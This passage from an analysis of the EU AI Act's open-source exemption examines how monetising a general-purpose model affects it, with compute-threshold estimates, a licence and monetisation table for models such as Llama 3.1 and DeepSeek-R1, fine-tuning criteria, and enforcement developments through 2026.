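Other critics have worried that large companies would obtain the exemption for models that are not really open. On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament sent a letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, signed the letter, which the Open Source Initiative hosts on its website.

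The members complained that a handful of very large companies called their models open source while restricting their use. They gave the example of Meta's Llama, saying that Meta prohibited developers from using it to train other AI systems and required anyone with a highly successful Llama-based product to negotiate a special licence. They said the companies also withheld some of their code and information about training data. The members asked the Commission to confirm that such models were not open source under the Act. The letter does not discuss monetisation, beyond describing exempt systems in passing as "distributed for free".

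The Commission largely granted the request about licences. Under its guidelines, a licence with a user threshold does not qualify for the exemption, and the Hugging Face guide lists Llama 3-8B as a model without it. The Commission did not require providers of exempt models to publish their training code or detailed information about their data, although they must still publish a training summary. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, released in October 2024, is stricter. As Kazeeva explains, it requires the complete code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The monetisation exclusion does not add such a requirement, because a company can give the weights away and keep its training methods secret.

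Kazeeva argues that the exemption really benefits providers outside the EU, which do not have to appoint a representative there. She attributes this to lobbying by large technology companies. She cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, in which industry and trade associations accounted for 185 of 277 meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament in 2023. She also points out that Meta asked in September 2023 for the open-source exemption to cover foundation models, which the final Act partly does. But the meetings show access more than influence, and Meta failed to get the exemption extended to "similarly permissive licences".

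Companies could also organise their activities to fit the exemption. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies ways firms might reduce their duties under the Act through conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and evasion, and one of its three categories concerns exemptions. For example, a firm might have a non-profit affiliate release an open model while a sister company sells a service the model needs in order to work. This would probably fail, because paragraph 86 covers such services without specifying who must sell them.

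Stricter rules on openness might also change which models companies release. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Tori Qiu, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a specialised use. A regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and sets the penalty for falling short. In this setting, the general-purpose model's initial performance determines whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition significantly affects how openly the first company releases it. The regulator does not set rules on how the developer earns money, so the result does not show whether the monetisation exclusion encourages or discourages open releases.

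## What the exclusion changes for open-weight releases since August 2025

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Whether the monetisation exclusion affects a release depends first on how much computation went into training the model, and then on the licence, which often settles the question before monetisation needs to be considered.

### Models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

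The exclusion matters only for models trained with roughly 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Below this range, a model is usually not general-purpose, so its provider has no duties for the exemption to remove. Above it, the Act presumes systemic risk, which rules out the exemption.

Developers can estimate where a model falls. For dense language models, which use all their parameters to process every token (a word or part of a word), the European Commission gives this approximation:

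training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six reflects about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the parameters. One example is the smaller version of Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025. It has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

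6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about seven times the lower limit and a fourteenth of the upper one. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, exceeds the upper limit at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would not qualify for the exemption under any licence.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model falls within the band. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the band, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million falls inside it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

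Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The guidelines have no separate formula for them, but the general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, so only the active parameters should count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token, and its developer reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is inside the band, while counting all of them would give 6.0 × 10^25, far above it.

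Both limits have exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose. For the upper limit, the provider must also count some compute used outside the training itself, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The exemption then ends when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not present systemic risk.

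### Six ways of releasing a model

The table applies the licence and monetisation tests to six kinds of release. It gives the terms the developers published at release, and later versions may have different terms.

| Release | Example | Licence test | Monetisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, optional paid API | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025, MIT licence | Passes | Passes |
| Free smaller model beside a closed premium one | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, August 2025, Apache 2.0 licence | Passes | Passes |
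| Non-commercial licence, paid commercial rights | Cohere's Command A, March 2025, Creative Commons non-commercial licence | Fails | Fails |
| User or revenue threshold | Llama 3.1, July 2024, 700 million monthly users | Fails | Uncertain |
| Hosted access without downloadable weights | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | Fails, as do the publication conditions | Fails if users must pay |
| Download that requires contact details | Llama 3.1 on Hugging Face | Fails because of the user threshold | Probably fails |

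DeepSeek sells access to R1 through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a hosted model. The Commission would not count these sales as monetisation, because anyone can download the weights and use them commercially without paying for the API.

OpenAI's sales of closed models such as GPT-5 do not affect gpt-oss-120b in this respect either. The model also appears to be within the compute band. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips, which is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples.

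A company's position is less certain if it offers open and premium versions from the same large pre-training run, because the Commission treats them as one model. Compute used to improve the premium version would probably count towards the total for both. If the total passed 10^25 FLOP, the open version would lose the exemption because of systemic risk, even though it is free. Companies can avoid this problem by using a separate pre-training run for each version.

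Cohere's licensing of Command A fails both tests because the licence prohibits commercial use, and companies that want commercial rights have to make an agreement with Cohere.

The Llama 3.1 licence requires a company to request separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Meta may refuse. The guidelines reject such thresholds in a licence, but they count a threshold as monetisation only if use above it requires payment, and Meta's licence sets no price. Whether Meta's threshold counts makes no practical difference, because the licence already disqualifies the model from the exemption. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator from October 2024, is a clearer case of monetisation because it requires organisations with annual revenue above $1 million to obtain an enterprise licence, which Stability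 AI charges for. The guidelines mention user thresholds and not revenue thresholds, but the same reasoning applies to both.

Mistral did not publish the weights of Medium 3, so the model cannot meet the Act's publication conditions, even if people could use it for free through a chatbot.

The contact form is the most difficult case. Meta's form on Hugging Face collects details such as name, date of birth and affiliation. Llama 3.1's licence already disqualifies it from the exemption, but a developer could put a similar form in front of a model with a permissive licence. Even without extra questions, Hugging Face's standard access gate gives the developer each user's username and email address. A developer that uses the gate only to make users accept the licence therefore receives personal data for a purpose other than security, and would lose the exemption under a strict reading of the Commission's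 personal data rule. It could avoid the problem by also offering an ungated download.

Of these arrangements, only the contact form in front of a permissively licensed model loses the exemption on monetisation alone.

### Documentation and representation in practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for the two documentation duties that a provider takes on when it loses the exemption. The form covers the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses, training process, data, compute and energy consumption. It marks which information is for downstream developers and which is only for the AI Office or national authorities, on request. Signatories also agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years and normally to answer downstream developers' requests within 14 days.

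A provider can comply without signing the Code, but the European Commission then expects it to explain how its own measures meet the duties, for instance by comparing them with the Code. The Commission says non-signatories may also receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine.

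An open-weight provider will often have done some of the required documentation already. To qualify for the exemption, it must publish the model's architecture, capabilities, limitations, and input and output types, along with the technical means needed to build the model into a product. The extra work is mainly recording how it trained and tested the model and how much compute and energy this took. This should be manageable with good internal records, but may not be if the provider has to reconstruct an old training run.

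The duty to appoint an authorised representative is hard to apply to a provider outside the EU that releases a model free of charge and starts charging later. The appointment is due before the model goes on the market, but the model is already on the market when charging starts, and the guidelines do not address this change. The representative and documentation duties probably begin when the provider starts to monetise the model, since the Commission expects documentation to stay current throughout the model's life. It is safest to appoint the representative and finish the documentation before charging anyone.

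Downstream developers benefit when a provider loses the exemption by monetising its model, because they are then entitled to documentation from the provider. Developers who build on an exempt model have to rely on what the provider has published.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third criterion

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further on their own data) can sell the result without taking on any of these duties. In the European Commission's view, they become the provider of the modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

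For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, a third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. To reach that, by the same formula as before, a developer would have to train all the parameters on about 5 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens, a large dataset for a specialised use, takes about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.007% of the original compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

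The threshold can be lower if the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission then sets it at a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the first figure corresponds to about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. If developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens, downstream users can estimate the original compute themselves and use the higher threshold.

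A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. It must also appoint a representative if it is outside the EU. Its exemption should depend on how it releases its own version. If it charges for access, it loses the exemption for the modified model, but the original provider keeps its own. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier cannot have the exemption, however it releases the model.

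### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), explains that the office can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A small company that wrongly claims the exemption therefore faces a ceiling of €15 million however low its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

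The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler infers from these requests, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the office expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose, drafted documentation and appointed a representative. He also describes new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream providers. His firm represents model providers under the Act, so it has a commercial interest in the duty to appoint a representative, but it also sees how the AI Office deals with providers.

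Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy, so the exemption does not protect them from questions about copyright. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. As of early December 2026, no publicly reported case appears to have depended on monetisation.

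Timing is probably one reason. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and of the models in the table, only gpt-oss-120b came out after the earlier date. The European Commission applies the later deadline to an older model throughout its life, so updates built on the same pre-training run should get it too. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify this in their copyright policy and training summary.

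The first monetisation case could plausibly begin with a complaint. Downstream providers have the right to complain to the AI Office about a model provider. A company that asked for documentation and was told only that the provider was exempt could argue that the provider was monetising the model.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has not changed the exemption or the 2027 deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes the chapter on general-purpose models only by removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the text on 16 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

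The amendments reduce some burdens for smaller companies, but these measures do not help model providers that lose the exemption. The simplified documentation form is for high-risk AI systems. The lower ceiling on fines for small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones, applies under Article 99, but the Commission fines model providers under Article 101.

### References to the Act on Hugging Face

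Little is known about how many developers rely on the exemption. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) provides the best available evidence, based on a search of Hugging Face for explicit references to the Act. The search covered public repositories of models, datasets and demonstration applications created up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. These repositories provided about 4.2 million cards (the pages on which owners describe their work), over a million discussions and more than 70 million commits (records of changes).

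Two coders classified the search results by hand and agreed on 96% of them before discussing the rest. After removing false matches and non-English texts, they had 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits. Only 0.033% of cards mentioned the Act. Of those, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two saying that the owner complied or that users were responsible for complying. Just nine claimed that the Act or part of it did not apply. In one of these, the owner treated the 10^23 FLOP criterion as a threshold in the Act, although it comes from the non-binding guidelines.

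Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that reliance on the open-source exemption may partly explain why so few owners report compliance. Their data cannot confirm this, because they searched for references to the Act, which a developer can leave out while relying on the exemption, and had no separate category for claims of exemption. The low percentage does not measure non-compliance either, because the Act does not require owners to mention it in a card, and many repositories contain datasets, applications or models too small to be general-purpose. The exemption also would not explain why owners do not mention copyright policies and training summaries, which exempt providers must still produce.

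The study does give reasons to doubt that every developer who relies on the exemption is entitled to it. It cites Stalnaker and colleagues, who found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence. Some of the others may state their terms elsewhere, but a model with no licence cannot qualify. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues do not include monetisation in their summary of the exemption's conditions. To find out how often the exclusion matters, researchers would have to identify the general-purpose models in the compute band and compare their licences, download conditions and paid services.
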